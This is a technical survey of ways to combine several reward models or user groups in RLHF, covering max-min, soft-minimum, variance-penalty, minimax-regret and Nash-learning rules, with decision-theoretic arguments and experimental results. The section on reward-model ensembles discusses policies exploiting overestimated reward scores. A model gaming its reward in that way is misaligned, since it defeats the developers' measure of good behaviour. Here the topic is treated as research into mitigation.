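The identity doesn't apply to the response-level minimum, because the opponent there chooses new weights for every response, putting all the weight on B for y1 and all of it on A for y2. No single set of weights can reproduce the resulting ranking. If A's weight is above 0.4, y1 has a higher average than y3, and if it is below 0.5, y2 does. At least one of these conditions always holds, so no weighted average of A's and B's scores ranks y3 first.

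*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al.) proves a lower bound on how far a policy trained on everyone's pooled comparisons falls short of the best policy for a particular group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. The paper calls this an impossibility result for alignment with a single reward. But by the identity above, the max-min policy it proposes is itself the best policy for a single reward, namely the average at the worst-case weights. The theorem therefore counts against the pooled reward but leaves open whether some other single reward would work.

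### Finding the weights in practice

Chakraborty and colleagues find the weights indirectly. At each step, their algorithm identifies the group whose average reward is currently lowest and updates the policy towards that group's reward model. If the algorithm converges, the share of updates devoted to each group acts as its weight. But it may not converge. The minimax theorem requires every mixture of two policies to be available as a policy, and averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not generally produce the mixture of their behaviour. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly notes that convergence guarantees for max-min training assume a convex problem and exact best responses, whereas real training adjusts a non-convex network using estimates of value.

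Son and colleagues avoid retraining the language model. Their method samples 16 candidate continuations of 16 tokens each, estimates how well each would turn out for every objective, computes the worst-case weights, and keeps the candidate with the highest weighted average. Keeping only the top candidate is a shortcut, and the guarantee applies only to the policy that samples from all three responses. In the running example, y2 has the highest average at the worst-case weights for β = 2, so always choosing it would give B eight points and A none. With real text, drawing the candidates at random restores some of the variety, but is unlikely to reproduce the policy's exact probabilities.

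A test of the method used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on prompts where being helpful can conflict with avoiding harm. GPT-4o rated each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer won if the lower of its two ratings was higher than the lower rating of the unmodified model's answer. The worst-case weights won on 59.1% of prompts and equal weights on 57.6%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with 1,024 prompts.

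Son and colleagues also report that a stronger KL penalty moves the weights towards equality. But the formula implies that when β is very large, all the weight should go to whichever source the reference policy serves worst, because the policy can hardly move. In the running example that source is B, and A's weight reaches zero at a β of about 36. The reported weights probably end up closer to equal because the algorithm starts from equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, which become smaller as the penalty grows.

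The opponent can also direct a model's training while leaving its final target open. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train one model that takes the desired weights from its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. The opponent gradually shifts training towards the weights that the model currently serves worst, and the user still chooses the weights afterwards. On most of their tasks, this gave the best range of trade-offs among the methods they compared, with less than half the training resources of the least demanding alternative.

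### When nobody knows the probabilities

The uncertainty argument for averaging assumes that the developer can say how likely each reward model is to be right. Economists have long asked how to make decisions without such probabilities, often using an example from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. No probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if the chance of red is below 50%, the chance of black must be above 50%.

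Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1989), explain the preference by replacing the single probability distribution with a set of distributions. A person values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the chance of red in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a $100 bet on either colour has a worst-case expected value of $30 (counting utility in dollars), compared with $50 for the first urn.

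They derive this rule from axioms about preferences. Several are standard: the preferences rank all options consistently, small changes in the options don't cause sudden reversals, and an option that is at least as good however things turn out is at least as good overall. The other two concern mixtures:

- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. An equal mixture of a bet on red and a bet on black has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so mixing can remove the uncertainty.
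- Certainty-independence: mixing two options with the same third option preserves their ranking if the third has the same value however things turn out. Expected utility theory requires this for every third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler restrict it because an option with a varying value could offset the risks of one of the two and not the other.

Reward models fit this framework if exactly one of them is right and nobody knows which. A policy is then an option whose value is v_A(π) if A is right and v_B(π) if B is right. Answering y1 with probability 4/9 and y2 with probability 5/9 has a value of 4.44 whichever model is right, and uncertainty aversion is a preference for this kind of hedge. The response-level minimum violates one of the standard axioms because it ranks y3 above this mixture, even though the mixture is better whichever model is right. If one model is right throughout, the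 axioms therefore support policy-level max-min and count against the response-level minimum.

The axioms give only limited support to the worst-case model, because they don't determine how large the set of probabilities should be. A set with one member gives ordinary averaging, which satisfies every axiom. Unrestricted max-min needs a set that contains every possible distribution, including certainty that A is right and certainty that B is right. A developer who has tested both models will rarely be that ignorant, so a restricted set of probabilities is a natural choice.

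It is also not obvious why ignorance should make someone look only at the worst case. Since Leonid Hurwicz's work in 1951, economists have also studied rules that consider the best case. Bardier, Dong-Xuan and Nguyen (2024), in *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst*, propose ranking one option above another only if it does at least as well in both the worst case and the best. They compare this to judging young basketball players by their "floor" and "ceiling". Their rule ranks y1 above y2 because both have a floor of 0, but y1 has a ceiling of 10 and y2 only 8. It doesn't rank y1 against y3, because y3 has the higher floor and y1 the higher ceiling. A rule that uses only the minimum ranks y3 above y1 and treats y1 and y2 as equals.

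### Rawls and the worst-off

If A and B are groups of people, neither one's reward model is the "right" one, so the case for max-min has to be moral. Chakraborty and colleagues base theirs on the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, under which society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible. The rule's best-known defender is the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know what position they will occupy or how likely each one is. Rawls argues that they would choose as if by maximin, comparing societies by their worst position, and would accept inequalities only if they benefited the worst-off.

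Rawls thought maximin was reasonable for uncertain choices only when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum they can secure, and would otherwise risk outcomes they could hardly accept. The choice between a blunt and a warm answer meets none of these conditions very well. A developer can often estimate how many users belong to each group, users do care about getting a better answer, and an unwelcome tone is tolerable. The conditions fit better when a low score represents serious harm to a group.

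Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. In his example, someone in New York chooses between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, under maximin the person should stay in New York, however small the risk. Harsanyi thought people behind the veil should instead reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone, as in his 1953 argument, which leads back to averaging.

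This example shows that maximin is a poor general rule for individual choices, but it doesn't refute Rawls's narrower claim. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that neither side has made a technical mistake about decision theory. Harsanyi's equal probabilities express an ideal of impersonality, in which everyone's utility goes into one total. Rawls excludes probabilities to express autonomy and reciprocity between people who must all be able to accept the result. If Moehler is right, no theorem about rational choice will settle which rule a developer should use.

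Harsanyi's other objection is harder to answer. Maximin gives the worst-off absolute priority, however little they gain and however much everyone else loses. In one of his examples, two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Maximin favours the patient with cancer.

Suppose a thousand reward models, one per source, score two possible responses. The first response scores 4 under every model. The second scores 100 under 999 of them and 3.9 under the last. Policy-level max-min always chooses the first, which gives up 96 points under each of 999 models to gain a tenth of a point under one. Randomizing between the responses doesn't help, because any probability on the second lowers the minimum expected score. The worst-case weights put all the weight on the last model,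 so the other 999 have no influence.

Rawls replied to examples like these that maximin is for the basic institutions of a society, where large gains for others would normally bring some benefit to the worst-off, and not for doctors deciding how to treat their patients. His reply supports policy-level max-min a little, because a policy covering millions of conversations is more like an institution than a single answer is, and a group that loses slightly on one prompt can gain on another. But reward scores are not guaranteed to rise together in the way Rawls expected benefits to in a well-ordered economy, so a developer would have to check whether they do.

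Prioritizing the worst-off group also requires knowing what it wants. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applied max-min training to film reviews with a simulated minority group. When the minority's share of the data fell from 20% to 1%, its average score fell from 0.673 to 0.590. Training on the group's true rewards would have given 0.808. The objective gave priority to the minority's reward model, but that model was inaccurate because it was trained on so little data.

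### Guarding against overestimates

Engineers who use the minimum to prevent reward hacking make a different argument, which doesn't depend on any view about ignorance or justice. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) train several reward models on the same data and give each response the lowest score from any of them. They argue that this stops the policy from exploiting a faulty model's high scores, as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward.

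Part of this is easy to prove. If at least one model scores each response no higher than its true reward, r_true, then the minimum is no higher either, so the policy's measured value never exceeds its true value. The model can differ from response to response, which gives the response-level minimum an advantage over policy-level max-min. Suppose the true rewards in the running example are 0 for y1, 0 for y2 and 4 for y3, so that A has badly overestimated y1 and B has badly overestimated y2. Averaging picks y1, which is worth 0. Policy-level max-min mixes y1 and y2, which has a worst-case score of 4.44 but is also worth 0. The response-level minimum picks y3 and gets 4.

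The choice between the two versions therefore depends on how the models go wrong. If one model is right about every response, the mixture of y1 and y2 is better than y3, and the response-level minimum is too cautious. If each model is right about some responses and wrong about others, the true scores could be (0, 0, 4) even though no model gives those scores, and the caution that Gadot and colleagues criticise is justified. Reward models that differ only through random variation in training seem closer to the second case. Groups of people with different tastes fit neither case, since each group can be right about what it wants.

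The stronger claim, that training cannot go wrong if one model avoids overestimating, does not follow, because the lowest score can rise while the true reward falls. Suppose the policy's usual answer has a true reward of 9 and a lowest score of 2, while another answer has a true reward of 5 and a lowest score of 4. Neither lowest score is an overestimate, but training moves the policy to the second answer, and the true reward drops by four points. To prevent this, the lowest scores must rank responses correctly as well as stay below the true reward. And since comparisons between responses don't determine where zero lies on a model's scale, "below the true reward" means little until the developer has put the models on a common scale.

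Using the minimum score can also concentrate training on one model's mistakes. Son and colleagues scored several complete answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, then chose the answer whose lower score was highest. This method won 54.2% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o with eight candidates, but only 52.6% with sixteen. Choosing by the average score won 56.3% with eight and 57% with sixteen. Son and colleagues attribute the decline to the harmlessness model, since choosing by its score alone also gave worse results as the number of candidates grew. If one objective usually has the lowest score, using the minimum mostly optimises that objective's reward model, and the other models offer little protection against its flaws.

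Coste and colleagues found that the response-level minimum reduced reward hacking in their experiments, but they acknowledge that such a conservative rule can sometimes harm performance. One cause is that the lowest of several noisy scores tends to fall below the truth. If five models make independent, normally distributed errors of the same size, their lowest score is on average about 1.16 standard deviations too low. With ten models, the gap grows to about 1.54. Responses that the models disagree about lose more than others, which changes the ranking, so an unusual and excellent answer can score below a familiar, mediocre one.

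## Rules between the average and the worst case

Several rules between the average and the minimum give low scores extra weight without making the result depend only on the lowest one. Minimax regret instead minimizes the largest gap between a source's score and the best score possible under that source.

### An opponent who pays to change the weights

The response-level minimum lets an opponent choose new weights for every response at no cost. A compromise between that and averaging is to charge the opponent for moving away from the developer's weights w. For one response with scores r_1 to r_K, the opponent picks weights q to minimise

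q_1 r_1 + … + q_K r_K + η KL(q ‖ w)

where η (eta) is the price of each unit of KL divergence. Let C = w_1 exp(−r_1/η) + … + w_K exp(−r_K/η), and let q* be the weights w_i exp(−r_i/η)/C. The expression then equals

η KL(q ‖ q*) − η log C

Only the first term depends on q, and it is zero when q = q*. The opponent therefore picks q*, which tilts the weights towards low scores, and the response is worth −η log C, or

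−η log [w_1 exp(−r_1/η) + … + w_K exp(−r_K/η)]

This rule is the soft minimum. Hahami and colleagues derive it for any distribution of possible rewards and note that finance already uses it as the entropic risk measure.

A very large η keeps the opponent from changing the weights much, so the soft minimum approaches the mean. As η approaches zero, the opponent can change the weights freely, and the soft minimum approaches the lowest score. For values of η in between, it lies between the lowest score and the mean. It also never exceeds r_i + η log(1/w_i) for any source i, which limits how much the other sources can make up for one low score.

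With equal weights, the responses in the running example have these values:

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 2 | 1.37 | 1.35 | 4 |
| η = 10 | 3.80 | 3.22 | 4 |
| η = 20 | 4.38 | 3.60 | 4 |

The value of y3 stays at 4 because both sources give it the same score. The top response changes from y3 to y1 when η rises above about 12.2. When evaluating y1, the opponent puts more than 99% of the weight on B if η is 2, but 73% if η is 10.

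For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set η equal to β, the coefficient of the KL penalty in training, though they say the two need not be equal. The link makes some sense because caution is most useful when a weak penalty lets the policy move far from its starting point. But a developer who collects better preference data has a reason to raise η and no obvious reason to change β.

They also derive an optimistic version, η log of the mean of exp(r/η), from a Bayesian argument in which uncertainty raises a response's value. With η = 2, y1's value would be 8.63. The soft minimum is therefore pessimistic because of the assumed opponent, not the uncertainty itself.

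Like the response-level minimum, this rule scores each response separately. Applying it instead to each source's average score across all the policy's responses would represent uncertainty about the sources' weights.

### The same formula as a moral rule

The formula also makes sense if the sources are people with different values and there is no single truth to be unsure of. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, take it from social choice theory. Their rule for N people is

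(1/α) log [(exp(α r_1) + … + exp(α r_N))/N]

With α = −1/η, this is the soft minimum with equal weights. At α = 0 it is defined as the average, which is the utilitarian rule. As α falls towards minus infinity, the ranking approaches leximin, which compares the worst-off people first and breaks ties by comparing the next worst-off. Leximin ranks y1 above y2 because both have a lowest score of 0, but y1's other score is 10 and y2's is 8. Positive values of α move the result towards the highest score.

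Park and colleagues defend the family with six axioms. Three are routine: raising someone's score never makes a response worse, everyone counts alike, and small changes in scores have small effects. The other three are more demanding:

- Independence of unconcerned agents: people who are indifferent between two responses do not affect how those two rank.
- Translation independence: adding the same constant to everyone's scores does not change the choice.
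- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: moving some reward from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, does not make the outcome worse. Only zero and negative values of α satisfy this.

On the moral reading, one way to choose η is to decide how much more a point should count for someone who is worse off. If two equally weighted people's scores differ by g points, an extra point for the worse-off person counts exp(g/η) times as much as one for the better-off person. A point for someone at 0 is worth about 2.7 points for someone at 10 when η is 10, and about 148 when η is 2. People will disagree about the right ratio, but they can discuss it. η is measured in points of reward, so doubling every score has the same effect on the ranking as halving η.

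Harsanyi objected that maximin gives the worst-off absolute priority, and even a slightly soft minimum avoids this. In the earlier example with a thousand models, the soft minimum chooses the response that all but one of them score at 100, as long as η is above about 0.015. But it gives small groups little protection. If η is 10 and a group with 1% of the weight scores a response at 0, the response's soft minimum can still be as high as 46.

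### Subtracting the variance

When the scores are close together compared with η, the soft minimum has a simpler approximation. Write each score as the mean m plus a deviation d_i. To second order, exp(−d_i/η) is 1 − d_i/η + d_i²/(2η²). The deviations average to zero, so the weighted mean of these terms is 1 + variance/(2η²). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −η gives

soft minimum ≈ mean − variance/(2η)

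Coste and colleagues had already proposed the right-hand side as "uncertainty-weighted optimization", in which the multiple of the variance can be chosen freely. Hahami and colleagues show that it exactly equals the soft minimum when the reward is normally distributed. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) uses a similar method, in which one reward model outputs a distribution for each response and training subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the reward.

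The variance of y1's scores is 25. With η = 20 the approximation gives 4.38, the same as the soft minimum to two decimals, and with η = 10 it gives 3.75. With η = 2 it gives −1.25, although neither source scores y1 below 0. For two equally weighted scores, the approximation falls below the lower score whenever they differ by more than 4η.

The variance also doesn't distinguish unusually low scores from unusually high ones. Suppose eight of ten models score one response at 6 and two score it at −4, while eight score another response at 2 and two score it at 12. Both responses have a mean of 4 and a variance of 16, so with η = 4 the variance rule values both at 2. The soft minimum values the response with two low scores at 1.30 and the one with two high scores at 2.81.

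Higher scores can also lower a response's value. With η = 2, if A's score for y1 fell from 10 to 4 and B's stayed at 0, the value would rise from −1.25 to 1. The same problem arises when investors weigh a portfolio's expected return against its variance. *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) observes that this approach "does not always prefer more to less", and *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) finds that using the standard deviation instead doesn't solve the problem.

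The portfolio paper's remedy is to let the investor set aside part of the gains before computing the mean and variance. For y1 with η = 2, the best choice is to set aside six of A's ten points, which gives a value of 1. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) expresses this remedy as an opponent's choice among non-negative weights. It also notes that an improvement may not raise the value under the repaired rule. In the example, raising A's score above 4 leaves the value at 1.

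The variance rule itself corresponds to an opponent who may use negative weights, provided they sum to one, and who pays

(η/2) [(q_1 − w_1)²/w_1 + … + (q_K − w_K)²/w_K]

For y1 with η = 2, that opponent gives A a weight of −0.75 and B a weight of 1.75, so A's approval counts against the response. If weights can't be negative, the opponent puts all the weight on B, and the value is again 1.

Valuing a response below its lowest score seems hard to defend if A and B are groups of users with accurately modelled values, because neither group gets −1.25 from y1. If A and B are instead noisy estimates of one true reward, that reward may be lower than both. Hahami and colleagues object that no distribution over the models' own scores can justify such a value, but a normal distribution fitted to those scores extends below the lowest of them, and a developer might reasonably believe in it. It would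 then even make sense for y1's value to fall when A's score rises, because a wider gap is evidence that the models' scores for that response are unreliable.

This defence needs a reliable estimate of the variance, which a handful of models cannot provide. With five models, Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's typical error at about 71%. They still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles because, they argue, other features of the distribution are even harder to estimate. A developer who follows this advice could prevent the most extreme penalties by never letting a response's combined score fall below the lowest score any model gave it.

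### A comparison in training

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) tested the average, the minimum, the variance penalty and the soft minimum on medical questions. The sources were the 5 to 17 criteria in each question's marking scheme, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether an answer met each one. The model being trained wrote 16 answers to each question. For each criterion, the researchers rescaled the scores across those answers to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then combined the scores across criteria. The soft minimum became stricter during training as η fell from 2 to 0.5.

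They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, five times for each rule, and tested them on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health questions. The table gives the average score at each run's best checkpoint and at the end of training for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models.

| Rule | 7B, best | 7B, final | 14B, best | 14B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
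| Minimum | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Variance penalty | 0.215 | 0.160 | 0.222 | 0.153 |
| Soft minimum | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

By the end of training, averaging did worse than the soft minimum at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The variance penalty matched the soft minimum at 7 billion, but at 3 billion it finished at 0.023, compared with 0.154 for the soft minimum and 0.111 for the average. Asking the judge for one overall score, with no criteria to combine, reached 0.242 at 14 billion parameters, close to the soft minimum's best.

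The results depended heavily on η. Montero and colleagues chose its schedule using single runs at 7 billion parameters on the same benchmark. The chosen schedule finished at 0.204, but one that started at η = 1 instead of 2 finished at zero. The experiment is therefore good evidence that averaging can fail, but weaker evidence about which alternative to use. The sources it combined were also aspects of a good answer, not people with conflicting values.

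In a separate test, the researchers added heavy random noise to one criterion's judgements. The soft minimum gave the noisy criterion 1.2 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 2.1 times under the minimum. The noise had no detectable effect on the benchmark score under either rule.

### Charging for distance from the barycentre

Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos also use an opponent who pays, but their opponent can propose any probability model μ of the insurer's losses, including one that no expert suggested. Their "Fréchet risk measure" is the highest value, over all μ, of

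(expected loss under μ) − F(μ)/(2γ)

where F(μ) is the weighted sum of squared distances that defines the barycentre, minus its smallest possible value, V. F is therefore zero at the barycentre, and the opponent pays for moving away from it. A larger γ (gamma) makes movement cheaper and the insurer more cautious. As γ approaches zero, the measure approaches the expected loss under the barycentre. As γ grows, it approaches the largest loss that could occur at all, which may be far above any expert's expected loss.

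Replacing the squared distance with KL divergence (and dropping the 2) gives the entropic formula again, with signs reversed for losses. This version starts from the geometric mean of the experts' distributions, so it fails if those distributions don't overlap.

In the Wasserstein version, by contrast, if the loss is a + bz for a single risk factor z, the measure equals the expected loss under the barycentre plus γb²/2. This extra margin is the same whether or not the experts agree, because subtracting V, the Fréchet variance, removes their disagreement from the penalty. Koundouri, Papayiannis and colleagues (2023) use V to measure how divided a group is in *Consensus group decision making under model uncertainty*.

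Applied to reward scores, with the sign reversed, this version gives every response a value equal to its mean score minus γ/2. With γ = 10, y3 gets a value of −1, even though both sources score it at 4. Such a deduction could make sense if the sources might all be wrong in the same direction, and an insurer can use a flat margin as a reserve against that. The deduction has no effect on training, because subtracting the same amount from every response leaves the ranking unchanged.

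Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos tested both versions on the premium an insurer would need to cover its total claims. They set the true expected total at about 5,000, created experts by randomly perturbing the true model, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. These are the average estimates with five experts and small perturbations:

| | Wasserstein | KL | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 5,001.8 | 5,658 | 5,660.3 |
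| γ = 0.1 | 5,679.7 | 11,633 | 5,659.2 |

They conclude that the Wasserstein measure is the most robust, but it gets its best result at γ = 0, where it includes no margin for caution. The test is scored by closeness to the true expected total, so any margin counts as an error. The results therefore can't show whether caution would have saved an insurer from ruin.

The Wasserstein barycentre's lead over the plain average is also puzzling, because a mixture of several models has the same mean as their barycentre. The expected total here is the expected number of claims times the expected size of a claim, so both methods should have come close to 5,000. The 13% gap may come from how the study calculated the plain average.

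### Minimax regret

A source's regret for a policy is the best average score any policy could get from that source minus the average score this policy gets. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret across the sources is smallest. Halpern and Leung (2018), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, credit the rule to Jürg Niehans and Leonard Savage.

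In their example, a robot delivering 1,000 cupcakes falls down some stairs and breaks either one or ten of them. The client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. Continuing is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 either way, and opening the box to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999 respectively. If the robot considers only the worst payoff, it should go back. But going back and continuing could each turn out 10,000 worse than the best choice. Checking is never more than 4,999 worse, so it minimises the largest regret.

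In the running example, without a KL penalty, A's best possible average is 10 and B's is 8. If the policy answers y1 with probability p and y2 otherwise, A's regret is 10(1 − p) and B's is 8p. Minimax regret sets p = 5/9, where both regrets are about 4.44. Adding some probability of y3 would not lower the larger regret, because y3's regrets are 6 and 4. Policy-level max-min gave y1 a probability of 4/9. Minimax regret gives it more because A's regret can reach 10, while B's can reach only 8.

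Adding seven points to all of A's scores would raise A's best average and its average for every policy by seven, so its regrets would not change. This is useful for reward models, whose zero is arbitrary. Max-min does not have this property. Minimax regret is max-min applied after subtracting each source's best possible value from its scores.

It therefore also chooses a policy that is optimal for a weighted average when training includes a KL penalty. With β = 2, and the penalty included in each source's best possible value, the weights are about 0.48 for A and 0.52 for B. They are nearly equal because the two sources have similar amounts to gain from training. Here is the resulting policy next to those from the soft minimum and the earlier rules:

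| | y1 | y2 | y3 | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% | 5.61 | 3.29 |
| Minimax regret | 42.2% | 29.9% | 27.9% | 5.33 | 3.51 |
| Soft minimum, η = 10 | 35.0% | 26.2% | 38.7% | 5.05 | 3.65 |
| Soft minimum, η = 2 | 17.5% | 17.3% | 65.2% | 4.36 | 3.99 |
| Policy-level max-min | 31.7% | 39.6% | 28.7% | 4.32 | 4.32 |

Regret is often less pessimistic than worst-case value. If a plausible reward model scores every response badly, it lowers every policy's worst-case value but adds little regret, because no policy would have done much better under that model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* makes this argument for training on regret, which also outperformed worst-case training in the paper's experiments.

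Halpern and Leung show how to move gradually from minimax regret to expected utility. They give each hypothesis a weight between 0 and 1, multiply its regret by that weight, and minimise the largest result. If A's model has a weight of 1 and B's has 0.5, the probability of y1 rises from 5/9 to 5/7. New evidence changes the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicted it. If only one hypothesis is left with any weight, the rule becomes ordinary maximisation of expected utility.

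The main objection to minimax regret is that its choice can depend on options it does not select. Suppose the policy must always give the same answer. The largest regrets are then 8 for y1, 10 for y2 and 6 for y3, so the rule picks y3. Now add a response that A scores at 20 and B scores at −20. The new response has a largest regret of 28, so the rule does not pick it, but it raises A's best possible score to 20. The largest regrets for the original responses become 10, 20 and 16, so the rule now picks y1.

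A language model's options include every text it could produce, so a source's best possible score may come from a strange response that its reward model overrates. This error would inflate the source's regret for every other response. Including the KL penalty in the best possible value reduces the problem, because the penalty lowers the value of a policy that favors responses that are improbable under the reference policy.

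## The case against one target for everyone

Without a KL penalty, no single policy in the running example can raise the average score above 5, or the lower of the two sources' averages above 4.44. A system that could tell A's users from B's could give the blunt y1 to the first group and the warm y2 to the second, for scores of 10 and 8. None of the rules so far can do this, because each trains one policy for everyone.

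That is one reason to think neither averaging reward models nor training against the worst one is right. Another is that people's choices may not fit any single ranking, so giving each response a single score can lose information even when everyone has to get the same policy.

### Voting between pairs of responses

In the 23-voter election from Conitzer and colleagues, voters prefer candidate X to Y by 12 to 11, Y to Z by 13 to 10, and Z to X by 15 to 8. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Whichever candidate a voting rule elects, a majority would have preferred someone else. A reward model can't represent this cycle because its scores always put the three candidates in order.

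A maximal lottery elects a probability distribution instead. If one candidate is drawn from it and one from any rival distribution, on average at least as many voters prefer the first candidate as prefer the second. In this election it gives X a probability of 3/11, Y 7/11 and Z 1/11. Against X, for example, it loses by one vote when it draws Y and wins by seven when it draws Z, but it draws Y seven times as often, so these cancel out. If one candidate beats each of the others, the maximal lottery always picks that candidate.

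Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to language models. They replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses at once and predicts what share of people would choose the first. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest value of

min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a random person prefers a response from π to one from a rival policy π′. The method, NLHF for short, takes its name from the Nash equilibrium, a situation in which neither player of a game can gain by changing strategy alone. It is also a max-min rule, but the opponent chooses a rival policy and can't change how much each person counts. In practice, Munos and colleagues train the policy against a geometric mean of its current and starting versions, with a KL penalty on both players.

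Pooled-label training is sensitive to how often each alternative appears in the data. A preference model largely avoids this because it compares two responses directly. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the maximal lottery either. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that adding a near-copy can affect it, no matter how close the copy is.

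Munos and colleagues also argue that NLHF reflects diverse preferences better. In their example, there are three responses, A, B and C. One type of person always prefers B to A, another A to C, and another C to B, and each type is indifferent about the other pairs. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, NLHF gives A, B and C probabilities of 35%, 35% and 30%. A reward model scores A slightly higher than the others, so without a KL penalty the trained policy would always choose A.

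This variety depends on the cycle. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) finds that, when two responses have almost equal support, both methods always choose the one with slightly more. It proposes instead giving each group's favourite a probability in line with the group's size. The running example has the same problem. With equal weights, y1 wins 50.01% of choices against y2 and 50.8% against y3, so the maximal lottery always picks y1. If A's weight falls to 49%, y2 wins about 51% against each of the others, and the lottery always picks y2. A KL penalty would prevent this jump, but with win rates so close to 50%, the policy would barely move from the reference policy unless the penalty was very small.

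### What choices alone can guarantee

Choices don't fully reveal how strongly people feel, so a method that sees only choices may miss the policy with the highest average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much it can lose. They put each user's utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that a user picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Here β is the sharpness of individual choices and has nothing to do with the KL coefficient. A method's distortion on a given population is

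(highest average utility any policy could achieve) / (average utility the trained policy achieves)

and its overall distortion is the worst value over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 5 means that users might get only a fifth of what was possible. With a KL limit, the comparison is with the best policy inside that limit. Given enough data, NLHF's distortion is at most

(β/2)(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

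This is about 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5 and 5.0 when it is 10.

The proof is short. The S-shaped curve σ has a slope of 1/4 at zero, where it is steepest. Let ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β be its average slope between 0 and β. For any utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv)

Let u be a user's utility for a response from the NLHF policy, and v the same user's utility for a response from the best policy. No allowed policy beats the NLHF policy, so the left side averages at least zero. The right side therefore does too, so the best policy's average utility is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the NLHF policy's. Substituting the expression for ℓ gives the bound.

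Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee less distortion if each user provides one comparison. Suppose β is 10 and 4.76% of users give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. Everyone else gives the special response 0 and the others 0.01. The two groups' preferences then balance out, so users choose each response in any pair half the time. The special response has five times the average utility of any other, but no method can identify it from the data.

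They also found that ordinary RLHF can do far worse, with distortion growing exponentially in β under a KL limit. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), trace this to a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the reference policy produces. When there is no mismatch and the fitted rewards are clipped before training, RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β, as NLHF's does. A developer who collects comparisons on the reference policy's own responses therefore has much less reason to switch to NLHF.

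Distortion also takes average utility as its standard, so it isn't an argument against averaging. If anything, it is a reason to use NLHF when someone wants the highest average but has only anonymous choices. If the running example's scores are divided by 10, so that β is 10, and A has a weight of 49%, NLHF picks y2, with an average of 0.408. The average for y1 is 0.49, which is only 1.2 times as high, even though A's users get nothing from y2.

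### Serving groups differently

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) starts from a case like the one that opened this section. Half of the users have utilities of 1 and 0 for two responses, and the other half have 0 and 1. Any lottery that is the same for everyone gives an average utility of 1/2. A policy that knows each user's type can give all users their preferred response, for an average of 1. Its distortion relative to the best single lottery is therefore 1/2, where a distortion of 1 would mean only matching that lottery.

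If groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF separately in each one. But a user may be a parent, over 50 and working from home, and can get only one answer. Training a separate policy for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, most with very little data. The paper's algorithm, GLHF, instead keeps one lottery and one weight per group. A user gets a weighted mixture of the lotteries for their groups, and each comparison they make updates all of those groups. The final policy averages the policies from every step of training.

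With enough data, no single lottery within the KL limit has a meaningful advantage over GLHF in any of the groups. The proof above then gives each group the same distortion bound that NLHF gives the whole population. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require more comparisons. The worst-case bound can't be improved if group membership reveals nothing about preferences. However, a group's distortion approaches 1 if its members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows.

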